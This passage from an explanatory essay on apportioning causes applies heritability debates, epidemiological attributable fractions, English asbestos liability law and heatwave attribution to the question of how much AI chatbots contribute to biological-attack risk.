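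She also criticises County Health Rankings, a project that scores American counties. Its model gave 40 percent of the weight to social and economic factors, 30 to health behaviours, 20 to clinical care and 10 to the physical environment. Researchers who tried to validate these weights found that the four factors together explained an average of 54 percent of the variation in health between counties in the same state, ranging from 2.7 percent in Arizona to 87.2 percent in Wyoming. According to County Health Rankings' *The evolution of the model*, the 2025 version no longer displays its weights but still uses them, with 50 percent for social and economic factors. Any index needs weights, and a ranking can use them without claiming that they measure causation, but it is a mistake to read them as causal shares.

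When several causes contribute to an outcome, their fractions need not sum to 100 percent. Krieger overstates this when she writes that they must sum to more than 100 percent. Her claim holds for causes that need each other, but not for interchangeable ones. If an attacker has a chatbot and a search engine and either would do, each has a but-for share of zero.

Her alternative is to estimate what a particular change would achieve. One study she cites calculated that a $15 minimum wage in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. That calculation did not require working out what percentage of deaths is due to low pay. In a commentary in *Health Services Research*, Austin Frakt and co-authors likewise conclude that splitting health into factors that sum to 100 percent is not useful for policy, and recommend evaluating interventions instead.

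### The cause that actually varied

Philosophers of biology have largely accepted Lewontin's criticism. Bourrat describes a consensus that heritability has minimal causal implications, although several authors still defend its use in explanations. But if genes and environment are equally necessary, it is puzzling that geneticists so often single out genes, apparently with good reason.

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that singling out one cause can reflect more than bias or convenience. He distinguishes causes that could make a difference from those that did so in a particular population. In classic experiments on eye colour in fruit flies, many cellular factors could have changed the colour, but they didn't vary among the flies in the experiment. One gene did vary, and its variation fully accounts for the differences in colour, so it was the actual difference maker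 regardless of what interested the geneticists.

On Waters's account, a share can be meaningful relative to a population. Where everyone eats an ordinary diet, genes account for all of the difference between people with and without PKU disability. Likewise, AI would account for all of any true difference between the two groups in the Active Site trial. But these are shares of a difference, not of the outcome itself. If two causes vary together, even the difference can contain an interaction term.

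Northcott (2009) identifies a further problem in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* He accepts that once we have chosen a population, the facts determine which cause made the difference. But choosing the population also limits which causes can vary, so it partly settles the answer in advance. If everyone in the population has a chatbot, access to a laboratory might explain who could build a virus, whereas if everyone has a laboratory, access to a chatbot might explain it. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters against a different objection by pointing out that he doesn't limit "actual populations" to those bred in a laboratory. His account therefore applies more widely, but it also leaves more populations to choose from.

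Philosophers have proposed other grounds for singling out a cause. *Causal selection in context* (2025) lists specificity, stability and proportionality among them. These may justify naming one cause in an explanation, but they don't determine what percentage of the effect is due to it.

### Strength relative to an alternative

Northcott's own proposal does give numbers. He defines the strength of a cause as its but-for difference relative to a stated alternative, which need not be the cause's absence. Dividing that difference by the actual effect gives the attributable fraction.

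He thinks Lewontin was wrong to rule out such comparisons for individuals. If the alternatives are no genes and no environment, the two causes tie, because there would be no plant in either case. But in his table, the 85-unit plant would have been 30 units shorter with average fertiliser and only 5 units shorter if it had been the normal breed. Relative to those alternatives, fertiliser was the stronger cause.

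Comparing different alternatives can reverse the ranking of the two causes. In an analysis of variance on the same table, fertiliser accounts for 97 percent of the variation in height. But suppose a farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which would raise average height by 3 units, or a complete switch to the modified breed, which would raise it by 5. The farmer should switch breeds.

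Interaction doesn't prevent the calculation either. In another invented example, Northcott supposes that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread antisemitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. Without unemployment the probability would have been 0.1, without the charisma 0.2 and without the antisemitism 0.3. Subtracting each of these from 0.8 gives strengths of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They sum to 1.8, more than twice the probability they are meant to explain, and Northcott sees nothing wrong with that. He also accepts that unemployment would have been a weak cause without the other two, since any one factor alone gives a probability of only 0.05. A cause has a different strength in each context, and he declines to pick one as its true strength.

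So Northcott restores a meaningful number for each cause but gives up dividing the whole among them. Each number also depends on the alternative to that cause, even when the causes are jointly necessary. In the earlier example, the attacker has independent 10 percent chances of getting AI guidance and DNA. If the alternative to each cause is its absence, each accounts for the whole risk of 1 percent. But if the realistic alternatives are a safeguard that cuts the chance of getting guidance to 8 percent and a screening rule that cuts the chance of getting DNA to 5 percent, AI's share becomes 20 percent and DNA's becomes 50 percent. Adopting both measures would reduce the risk to 0.4 percent. This is a cut of 60 percent, less than the 70 percent sum of the shares, because some attacks would be stopped by either measure alone.

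## Smoking and asbestos: attributable fractions that add up to more than 100 percent

Epidemiologists have calculated but-for shares since the early 1950s, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer. Doll used their data to estimate that 1,875 of 11,189 lung cancers would have occurred even if nobody had smoked, according to *Population attributable fraction*, an article in the *BMJ*. The other 9,314 cases are 83 percent of the total, and this share is smoking's attributable fraction.

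In a 1953 paper on lung cancer, Morton Levin showed how to get the fraction from two numbers, as Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* explains. One is the proportion of the population with the exposure, *f*. The other is the relative risk, *R*, which is the number of times the exposure multiplies the risk. The formula is

attributable fraction = *f*(*R* − 1) / [1 + *f*(*R* − 1)].

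If the risk without the exposure is *r*, people with the exposure have a risk of *Rr*. When a fraction *f* of the population is exposed, the average risk is *r*[1 + *f*(*R* − 1)]. If nobody were exposed, the average would be *r*. The attributable fraction is the difference, *rf*(*R* − 1), divided by the average risk, which gives *f*(*R* − 1)/[1 + *f*(*R* − 1)].

Suppose chatbots make would-be attackers five times as likely to succeed. If every attacker uses one, *f* is 1 and the fraction of risk attributable to AI is 4/5, or 80 percent. This is the same 1 − 1/*R* formula used above for the laboratory trial. If only one attacker in ten uses a chatbot, the fraction is 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent. AI's share of the risk can therefore grow as more attackers use chatbots, even if the models stop improving.

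In *Relative risks, the probability of necessity, and attributable fractions*, Webster shows that if an exposure never protects anyone, the attributable fraction for the population equals the fraction among exposed cases multiplied by the proportion of cases that were exposed. In the example, the tenth of attackers who use chatbots account for 36 percent of the successes. The attributable fraction among their successes is 80 percent, so the fraction for the population is 80 percent of 36 percent, or 29 percent.

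The formula gives a causal answer only if the exposure causes the disease and people with and without the exposure are otherwise alike. If the attackers who use chatbots are also the most determined ones, some of their fivefold advantage comes from determination. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but nobody can randomly assign people to decades of smoking. The formula also assumes that removing the exposure would change nothing else. An attacker without a chatbot might recruit a trained biologist instead, in which case removing chatbots would reduce the risk by less than the formula implies.

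### Lung cancer in Telemark

Much of the writing on joint causes uses one set of lung cancer risks, from a study of men in the Norwegian county of Telemark by Hilt and colleagues, *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway* (1986). Luo and colleagues give them as follows:

| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
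| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Hilt and colleagues surveyed men aged 40 and over at a single time. Of the 21,453 who answered the questionnaire, 18 percent reported having worked with asbestos. The researchers estimated that about 270 of the men would develop lung cancer in the next ten years, so the four risks look like projections, not counts of cancers that had occurred. *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks* (1999) supports the pattern in these risks. It examines 12 studies, and in every one the estimated effect of the two exposures together was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

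Among 10,000 men with both exposures, the table implies 451 cases of lung cancer. Assuming the risks reflect causal effects, there would have been 67 cases if none of the men had smoked, so smoking accounts for 384 cases, or 85 percent. There would have been 95 cases if none of them had worked with asbestos, so asbestos accounts for 356 cases, or 79 percent. The two fractions add up to 164 percent.

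Removing both exposures would leave 12 cases. The joint attributable fraction is therefore 439 out of 451, or 97 percent.

These percentages all apply to men with both exposures. Asbestos accounts for a smaller share of the cancers among all smokers, because most smokers never worked with it. If 18 percent of them had, asbestos would account for 40 percent of their cancers, by Levin's formula with a relative risk of 4.51/0.95.

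### Why the fractions overlap

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of causation that explains the excess over 100 percent. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) introduces the model with the example of a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the bulb works, the wiring is sound and the power is on. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

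In Rothman's model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease, and each member of the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists draw a sufficient cause as a pie whose slices are its components. If any component is missing, that set does not produce the disease.

Most diseases have several pies. For lung cancer, one pie might consist of smoking, asbestos and some unknown susceptibility. Another might contain smoking but not asbestos, a third asbestos but not smoking, and a fourth neither.

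The components of a pie don't have to act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe someone who breaks a hip on an icy path partly because a head injury years earlier had damaged their balance. The components don't have to affect each other either. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a disease that requires two independent stages, each with a 1 percent chance. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2 percent, and another raises the chance of the second to 5 percent. The risk of disease is then 0.01 percent with neither exposure, 0.02 or 0.05 percent with one, and 0.10 percent with both. The interaction term is 0.04 percentage points, or 40 percent of the risk with both exposures, even though neither exposure changes the other's effect on its stage. An AI model that helped only with designing a pathogen and equipment that helped only with building it would interact in the same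 way.

A man whose lung cancer came from the pie with both smoking and asbestos would have escaped it if he had avoided either exposure. His case therefore counts among both the 384 attributable to smoking and the 356 attributable to asbestos. Those numbers add up to 740, which is 301 more than the 439 cases that removing both exposures would prevent.

This 301 is the interaction term, and the number of men who needed both exposures could be higher. For some men either exposure might have been enough, as with the interchangeable chatbot and search engine, and their cases appear in neither the 384 nor the 356. If neither exposure ever prevents lung cancer, the Telemark risks are compatible with both columns of this table and with anything in between:

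| Cases among 10,000 men with both exposures | Fewest that needed both | Most that needed both |
|---|---|---|
| Needed both exposures | 301 | 356 |
| Needed smoking only | 83 | 28 |
| Needed asbestos only | 55 | 0 |
| Either exposure was enough | 0 | 55 |
| Would have occurred with neither | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 451 | 451 |

In both columns, removing smoking prevents 384 cases and removing asbestos prevents 356. Luo and colleagues calculate that between 67 and 79 percent of cases needed both exposures. Further data on these four risks could not narrow that range.

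The assumption that an exposure never prevents the outcome is plausible for smoking and lung cancer. VanderWeele and Knol think it would be wrong for alcohol and stroke, because alcohol may protect some people and harm others. It is also doubtful for chatbots, because the models in the Active Site trial gave some novices advice that could not have worked. AI may therefore have helped some people succeed and caused others to fail who would have succeeded without it.

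Even without this assumption, we can show that many of the lung cancers needed both exposures. For Telemark, subtracting the two single-exposure risks from the joint risk, without adding back the risk with neither exposure, gives 4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.89 percent. So at least 64 percent (2.89/4.51) of the cases among men with both exposures were in men who would not have developed lung cancer with either exposure alone.

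### A sum of 164 percent is not a mistake

The figures of 85 and 79 percent are both correct if each is the proportion of cases that removing one exposure would prevent. In *Why population-attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (2004), Rowe, Powell and Flanders defended totals above 100 percent because several risk factors can contribute to the same case. Columbia Public Health describes a continuing debate about whether the fractions from a single statistical model may sum to more than 100 percent.

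Rowe and his co-authors seem to be right, because the two figures describe alternatives. A health ministry would be wrong only if it added them and expected to prevent 740 cases when there were only 451.

The number of cases a second measure prevents depends on which measure came first. Removing asbestos prevents only 55 further cases if smoking has already been removed, while removing smoking prevents 83 further cases if asbestos has already been removed. Epidemiologists who want shares that add up can average each cause's contribution over the possible orders of removal. The result is called the average attributable fraction, a form of the Shapley value.

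A government judging a package of measures against both AI and made-to-order DNA would need their joint fraction. If each had an attributable fraction of 80 percent, the joint fraction could be from 80 to 100 percent, provided neither cause ever prevents an epidemic.

### Cases that would have happened later anyway

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, to which the exposure contributed at all. Every excess case is etiologic, but an exposure can also contribute to a disease that the person would have developed anyway, by making it occur sooner. So when 85 percent of cases are attributed to smoking, smoking may also have contributed to some of the other 15 percent, although people often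 read the figure as ruling that out.

Their main example is soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, six in the last five years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent.

The radiation may have made all 24 leukemias occur five years early. Without it, the last six would have occurred after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would still have occurred within that period. The radiation would then have contributed to all 24 cases, so the etiologic fraction would be 100 percent. Alternatively, the radiation may have caused mutations that led to leukemia in six soldiers and had no effect on the rest, which would make the etiologic fraction 25 percent.

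A perfect comparison group could show that 18 cases would have occurred without radiation, but it could not distinguish these two possibilities. Even a study of a million soldiers could not do so without knowledge of how radiation leads to leukemia. In general, researchers can estimate the excess fraction from rates, but not the etiologic fraction, for which the excess fraction is only a minimum. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, also say that attributable fractions do not measure the proportion of cases that each exposure causes.

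The two can differ by 100 percentage points. Greenland and Robins imagine following Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which in those days killed everyone who developed symptoms. Rabies caused all of their deaths, but after 120 years the excess fraction is zero, because all of them would have died by then even without rabies.

AI could have a similar effect on a weapons programme. Suppose that a state would have built and released a pathogen in 2032 without AI, but does so in 2029 with its help. AI's attributable fraction is 100 percent for the period up to 2030 and zero for the period up to 2035. AI's role in the epidemic is the same in both calculations, which differ only in their end date.

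This does not make the etiologic fraction the better measure, because it doesn't reflect how much life is lost. Greenland and Robins compare the genetic conditions that cause Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, and Huntington's disease, which people usually survive well into adulthood. Both may have etiologic fractions for death near 100 percent, although Tay-Sachs takes away far more years of life. Where timing matters, they suggest estimating it directly, for instance as years of life lost. For the weapons programme, that would be the three years by which AI hastened the epidemic.

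The length of the period affects AI's share of the risk even when AI does more than hasten events. Suppose AI doubles the rate of man-made epidemics from a constant 0.5 per hundred years to a constant 1. AI's share of the rate is 50 percent in every year. But the chance of at least one epidemic in a century is 63 percent with AI and 39 percent without it, so AI's share of that chance is 38 percent. Greenland and Robins treat the share of the rate as a third kind of attributable fraction, separate from the excess and etiologic fractions.

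### Using an attributable fraction

Because attributable fractions overlap, subtracting some of them from 100 percent does not give the share due to other causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to people's work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that little was left for work to explain. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because a cancer that is due to smoking can also be due to work. The 40 percent estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtraction. The readers in Krieger's example who added up Doll and Peto's percentages made a related mistake.

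The size of an attributable fraction depends on how broadly the analyst defines the exposure. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) points out that being over 15 could have an attributable fraction of 100 percent for breast cancer, which would explain nothing about the disease. Widening the definition raises the fraction whenever the people newly included are at higher risk than those still left out. An analyst who counts only chatbots as AI might attribute a modest share of biological risk to AI. If she also counts the machine learning in search engines and translation software, almost every attacker becomes an AI user, and the share will probably rise even though the danger hasn't changed.

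Removing a cause can prevent more cases in the group where it accounts for a smaller fraction of them. In the Telemark data, asbestos accounts for 82 percent of lung cancers among non-smokers who worked with it and 79 percent among smokers who did. Yet keeping 10,000 men away from asbestos would prevent 55 cases if they were non-smokers and 356 if they were smokers. VanderWeele and Knol conclude from these data that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the risk ratios suggest the opposite. Similarly, AI could account for most of a very small risk from novices and a minority of a much larger risk from trained scientists, and the scientists' use of AI might still matter more.

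Like heritability, an attributable fraction calculated for one population may not hold in another. Greenland and Robins warn against treating such fractions as biological constants, because they depend on how common the other component causes are.

If the Telemark risks are causal, 85 percent of the lung cancers among men with both exposures would not have occurred in the period studied if those men had never smoked. A campaign to help them quit would prevent a smaller share, because former smokers keep some of the extra risk. Levine argues that an attributable fraction can be read as a forecast of prevention only if some specific intervention could reduce exposed people's risk to that of unexposed people without changing anything else. In her example of obesity, better diets, liposuction and a catastrophic food shortage could all reduce the number of obese people, but would have very different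 effects on deaths.

The interventions available for AI differ at least as much. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, but an attacker may then switch to another model. If a company has already released its model for download, people can keep using their copies whatever the company does next. An estimate of the risk in a world that never had AI would not show how much either company could reduce the risk now.

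## Asbestos disease in court: the but-for test and the rules that replaced it

Epidemiologists can let attributable fractions overlap, but a judge deciding a claim for damages has to say who pays and how much. English courts start with the but-for test. Lord Phillips explains in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case, that claimants must show they would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. They must show this on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not.

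The but-for difference compares two levels of risk, whereas the but-for test gives an all-or-nothing answer about one person's injury. Lord Phillips recounts the case of a 13-year-old boy who fell out of a tree and injured his hip. The hospital carelessly took five days to diagnose the injury, and the hip became permanently disabled. According to the medical evidence, there was a 25 percent chance that prompt diagnosis would have prevented the disability. The trial judge held that the hospital had deprived the boy of that chance. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed and held that he had not proved causation, because the disability had probably been inevitable from the moment he fell.

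### Too many causes, or none

When two causes are jointly necessary, both pass the but-for test. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Scott gives the example of two careless drivers who collide and injure a pedestrian on the pavement. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can claim all the damages from either driver, but can collect them only once. The driver who pays can then seek a contribution from the other. Two shares of 100 percent therefore cause courts little trouble when they decide what the victim receives, but they do cause trouble when the damages have to be divided between the drivers.

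The but-for test fails in a different way when each cause would have been enough on its own. Suppose two people separately start fires, and either fire would have burned down a house. The house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, so under the test neither person caused the damage. The interchangeable chatbot and search engine would likewise not count as causes.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a way to fix the but-for test in a 1985 article, *Causation in Tort Law*. On his test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn down the house, even without the second fire. Without the first fire, the timber and the wind would not have been enough. The first fire was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning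 so was the second. Rothman's sufficient causes express much the same idea for diseases.

Wright's test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each one contributed. Suppose that five units of a pollutant will kill the fish in a lake, and that one factory releases four units while two others release one each. The fish would still have died if only one of the small factories had released nothing, so neither is a cause under the but-for test. Wright's test counts all three factories as causes, because the four units plus one from either small factory are just enough to kill the fish. But it doesn't distinguish the factory that released four units from those that released one. If an epidemic needed both an AI model and made-to-order DNA, the test would likewise count both as causes without assigning a percentage to either.

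### One disease under four rules

English courts faced a different problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by asbestos. Many victims had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers, and nobody could tell whose dust had caused the disease. A court can't apply Wright's test to such a case without knowing which exposures belonged to the sufficient set.

The House of Lords faced this problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002). The medical evidence was that a single fibre, a few fibres or many fibres might have caused the disease, and that none of these was more probable than the others. The victims could not show that any particular employer had probably caused their illness, and the Court of Appeal had rejected their claims. The Lords allowed the claims, holding that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.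 Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a disease it had not caused, but he thought leaving victims with nothing would be worse. He also pointed out that under the ordinary rule an employer could escape these claims by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere.

The House of Lords decided in *Barker* how much each employer had to pay, which *Fairchild* had left open. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks in 1958 for a company that later became insolvent, for about six months in 1962 for a company that became Corus, and for short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The lower courts held Corus liable for all of the damages, less 20 percent for Mr Barker's own carelessness. The Lords decided that Corus should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer was liable for creating a risk,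 then the risk was the damage. He said chances can be divided even when a disease can't, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one.

If doses of asbestos add to the risk the way raffle tickets add to the chance of winning, there is no interaction term, and the risk can only be divided by exposure. But Lord Phillips wrote in *Sienkiewicz* that the theory that a single fibre triggers mesothelioma had been discredited, and that early and late exposures might reinforce each other. In that case, an employer's share of the exposure need not equal its share of the causation. He still expected courts to use exposure data to divide damages between employers, because they had nothing better.

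Parliament reversed *Barker* less than three months after the decision. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes each negligent employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma. An employer who pays can claim contributions from the others, normally according to how long each one exposed the victim. *Insurance Law Monthly* attributes the change to a major public outcry. The explanatory notes by the Department for Constitutional Affairs (2006) give practical reasons. Under *Barker*, victims bore the loss when an employer was insolvent, and they had to trace every employer they could, often while seriously ill.

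An invented case illustrates the effect of these changes. One employer is responsible for a fifth of a victim's exposure, the damages are £100,000, and the other employers are insolvent and uninsured.

| Rule | What the employer pays |
|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for test | Nothing |
| *Fairchild* (2002), as lawyers then understood it | £100,000 |
| *Barker* (May 2006) | £20,000 |
| Compensation Act (July 2006) | £100,000 |

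The fivefold change in the amount owed between May and July 2006 came from a decision about who should bear the loss when some employers can't pay, not from anything doctors learned in those months.

Guernsey has the same common law as England in this area but no equivalent of the Act. In *Zurich Insurance PLC UK Branch v International Energy Group Limited* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had exposed him to asbestos for 27 years and had been covered by the insurer for six of them. The court held that *Barker* still applied in Guernsey, so the insurer owed 22.08 percent of the compensation. A majority added that under the English Act the insurer would have had to pay all of it first and then recover the rest from others.

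The same difference exists within England between two diseases. The Act covers only mesothelioma, and James Heneghan died of lung cancer. His family sued six employers, who were together responsible for 35.2 percent of his asbestos exposure. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the six owed £61,600 of the £175,000 in damages. If he had died of mesothelioma, the Act would have made each of them liable for the full £175,000.

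### Full liability for an 18 percent increase in risk

*Sienkiewicz* tested how small a contribution could make an employer fully liable. Enid Costello worked at a factory from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma at 74. She breathed small amounts of asbestos dust there, as well as the asbestos everyone breathes outdoors. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, a relative risk of about 1.18.

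The company argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled the risk. Courts had used this test for other diseases. It follows from the attributable fraction among exposed cases, which is more than half only when the relative risk is more than 2. For Mrs Costello the fraction was about 15 percent. The trial judge applied the test and dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and the Supreme Court agreed, so the company was liable in full.

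Lord Phillips thought the statistics on mesothelioma too weak to settle causation, particularly for people with light exposure. He added that even perfect statistics would not always justify using the doubling test. If each of four careless employers had a 25 percent chance of being the one that caused a disease, none of them would be liable under the test.

Another objection to using the test to clear a defendant is that, as Greenland and Robins showed, the attributable fraction is only a minimum for the proportion of cases to which an exposure contributed. A relative risk of 1.18 therefore doesn't establish that the factory's dust probably played no part in Mrs Costello's cancer, or that it did play a part. The full liability came from the special rule for mesothelioma.

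### Blame as well as risk

In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann limited the *Fairchild* exception to rival causes that work in the same way. He thought it did not cover a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. The employer can still be liable under the ordinary test if asbestos more than doubled the smoker's risk. The court may then reduce the damages for the smoker's own carelessness (contributory negligence).

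These reductions don't follow the relative risks. In *Badger v The Ministry of Defence*, decided in 2005, smoking had multiplied a man's risk of lung cancer by ten and asbestos had multiplied it by five, but the judge took only 20 percent off the damages. In the later case of *Blackmore*, the employer's expert put the relative risk from smoking at four to five times that from asbestos, and the employer asked for a reduction of at least 85 percent, according to the law firm Brachers. The court reduced the damages by 30 percent, and the Court of Appeal upheld that figure in 2017, as Keoghs, another law firm, reports. The central question in the appeal was whether the reduction should depend on causal strength alone. The judges also took blame into account, which 12KBW's *Asbestos Lung Cancers* (2017) describes as the employer's moral culpability compared with the lesser culpability of the smoker.

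### Estimating the cases and choosing the shares

Luo and colleagues separate the factual part of such a decision from the part that is a choice. They begin with a worker who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer, and ask what would have happened to him with only one exposure or neither. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, his case must be one of five types. A chosen rule divides responsibility between the causes within each type. The worker's type is unknown, so they average the shares, weighting each type by its probability.

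The table shows three of their rules and the averages each gives for the Telemark data. Each entry lists the percentages for smoking, asbestos and background causes, in that order.

| Type of case | Active-only rule | Balanced rule | Workplace-oriented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed both exposures | 50 / 50 / 0 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
| Needed smoking only | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 80 / 20 / 0 |
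| Needed asbestos only | 0 / 100 / 0 | 10 / 50 / 40 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Either exposure was enough | 50 / 50 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Would have occurred with neither | 0 / 0 / 100 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 0 / 10 / 90 |
| Average for the worker | 51.77 / 45.57 / 2.66 | 32.55 / 30.07 / 37.38 | 40.20–41.42 / 56.19–57.41 / 2.39 |

The active-only average is the same for both of the extreme mixes of the 451 Telemark cases given earlier. With the fewest cases that needed both exposures, smoking gets half of 301 and all of 83, which makes 233.5 cases, or 51.77 percent. With the most, it gets 178 + 28 + 27.5, which is 233.5 again. The data can't show how many cases are of each type, but under this rule the uncertainty cancels out. (The result is also the Shapley value.)

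Under the workplace-oriented rule it doesn't cancel out, which is why the last column has ranges. The ranges are only about 1.2 percentage points wide, while asbestos's share varies from 30 to 57 percent depending on the rule. Better data on which exposures each person needed to get the disease could narrow the ranges, but not show which rule to use.

The mix of types is estimated from the four risks, assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone and that people with different exposures are otherwise alike. Everything in the table above the bottom row is chosen. Luo and colleagues say that a full analysis of how to choose such rules is beyond the scope of their work. Two of the rules depart from Wright's test by giving asbestos 20 percent of the responsibility for cancers that needed only smoking. For the workplace-oriented rule, Luo and colleagues explain this share as a charge for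 creating a hazardous environment. That resembles *Fairchild*, where an employer could be liable for a risk whether or not it had caused the disease.

Different rules can still give the same cause the larger share. In a second, invented dataset, Luo and colleagues raise the risk for asbestos alone from 0.67 to 4 percent and leave the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then gets the larger share under every rule they try. Even the rule designed to favour blaming smoking gives smoking at most 33.46 percent.

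### Responsibility for an epidemic

The same method works on the earlier invented example, in which biological risk is 1 percent with both AI and biotechnology, 0.4 percent with biotechnology alone, and 0.1 percent with AI alone or neither. If neither cause ever prevents an epidemic, 60 percent of the risk requires both, 30 percent requires only biotechnology, and 10 percent would exist anyway. If only causes that made a difference are held responsible, AI's share depends only on how the 60 percent is divided. An equal split gives AI 30 percent of the total. AI's share would be 15 percent if three quarters of the blame for those cases went to a DNA seller who ignored a suspicious order, and 60 percent if all of it went to an AI company that had removed its safeguards.

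A court would judge particular companies, not "AI" or "biotechnology". In a deliberate attack there would also be an attacker who intended the harm, and none of the asbestos cases had one. Someone who thinks the attacker deserves nearly all the blame could assign the AI company and the DNA seller a few percent each and still accept every number in the four-cell table.

The *Fairchild* exception would probably not cover a dispute between an AI company and a DNA seller, because advice and DNA contribute to an attack in different ways. A closer parallel would be a case in which an attacker had consulted several companies' chatbots and nobody could establish whose advice had mattered. A court could then clear every company, hold each liable for all of the damage, or hold each liable in proportion to its share of the risk.

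## Heatwaves: attributing an event to warming and warming to its emitters

Anyone who sues over a heatwave faces both difficulties from the asbestos cases. A heatwave can happen without global warming, just as lung cancer can develop without asbestos, and many emitters contributed to the warming. Climate scientists treat these as separate problems, estimating first how much the warming changed the heatwave and then how much each emitter added to the warming.

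In the summer of 2003 Europe had an exceptional heatwave, and Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, estimated the human influence on it. They began by defining the event as a summer in which the average temperature over a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean was at least 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 average. Since records began in 1851, only 2003 had passed that threshold. They then used a climate model to estimate two probabilities. One, *p*₁, is the chance of such a summer in the climate of the 1990s. The other, *p*₀, is the chance in the same decade without human influence on the climate. The ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ gives the number of times human influence multiplied the risk, and

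fraction of attributable risk = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁.

This is the attributable fraction from epidemiology, applied to a single Earth instead of a population of patients. According to the IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, the best estimate for 2003 was 0.75, which means that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. Stott and his co-authors were more than 90 percent confident that the risk had at least doubled. English courts have used a doubling of risk as the threshold in some disease cases.

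They write that whether warming caused the heatwave, in a simple deterministic sense, is an ill-posed question, because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate (quoted on the science blog Inkstain, 2004).

Nobody can observe *p*₀, so climate scientists calculate it with a model. The same cell of the four-cell table is missing for biological risk, but climate scientists have physical laws and long temperature records to build on. Even so, a research group can often run a large climate model only 10 to 100 times, and a once-in-a-thousand-years summer will probably not appear in any of those runs. Researchers therefore fit a statistical curve to the hottest summers they have and extrapolate from it. The IPCC noted that Stott and his co-authors assumed that warming had raised average summer temperatures without making summers more variable. Other research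 suggested that drying soils might also increase the variability, which would make extreme summers even more common.

### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010 western Russia was more than 5 °C warmer than usual. About 55,000 people died, and the year's harvest fell by a quarter. Within 18 months, two groups of scientists had published seemingly opposite explanations.

In *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011), Dole, Hoerling and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural. A high-pressure system had stayed over the region for weeks, as in earlier Russian heatwaves. They found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009. They also ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide levels of July 2010. On average the models produced only a weak response to these conditions,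 although some runs produced a similar weather pattern by chance.

Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, estimated an 80 percent probability that Moscow's July record would not have occurred without warming. They separated the city's temperatures into a slow trend and random year-to-year variation, and simulated the series 100,000 times. With the trend, they expected five times as many new records in the last decade as without it. One record in five would therefore have happened without warming, which leaves 80 percent that would not.

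*Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) showed how both conclusions could be right. Volunteers' computers ran a climate model about 1,200 times for the 2000s and 1,600 times for the 1960s. In the model, a heatwave as severe as that of 2010 came once every 99 years in the 1960s and once every 33 years in the 2000s. The fraction of attributable risk is therefore 1 − 33/99, or 67 percent. But a once-in-33-years heatwave was only about 1 °C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. Since July 2010 was more than 5 °C above average, warming accounted for less than a fifth of the extra heat.

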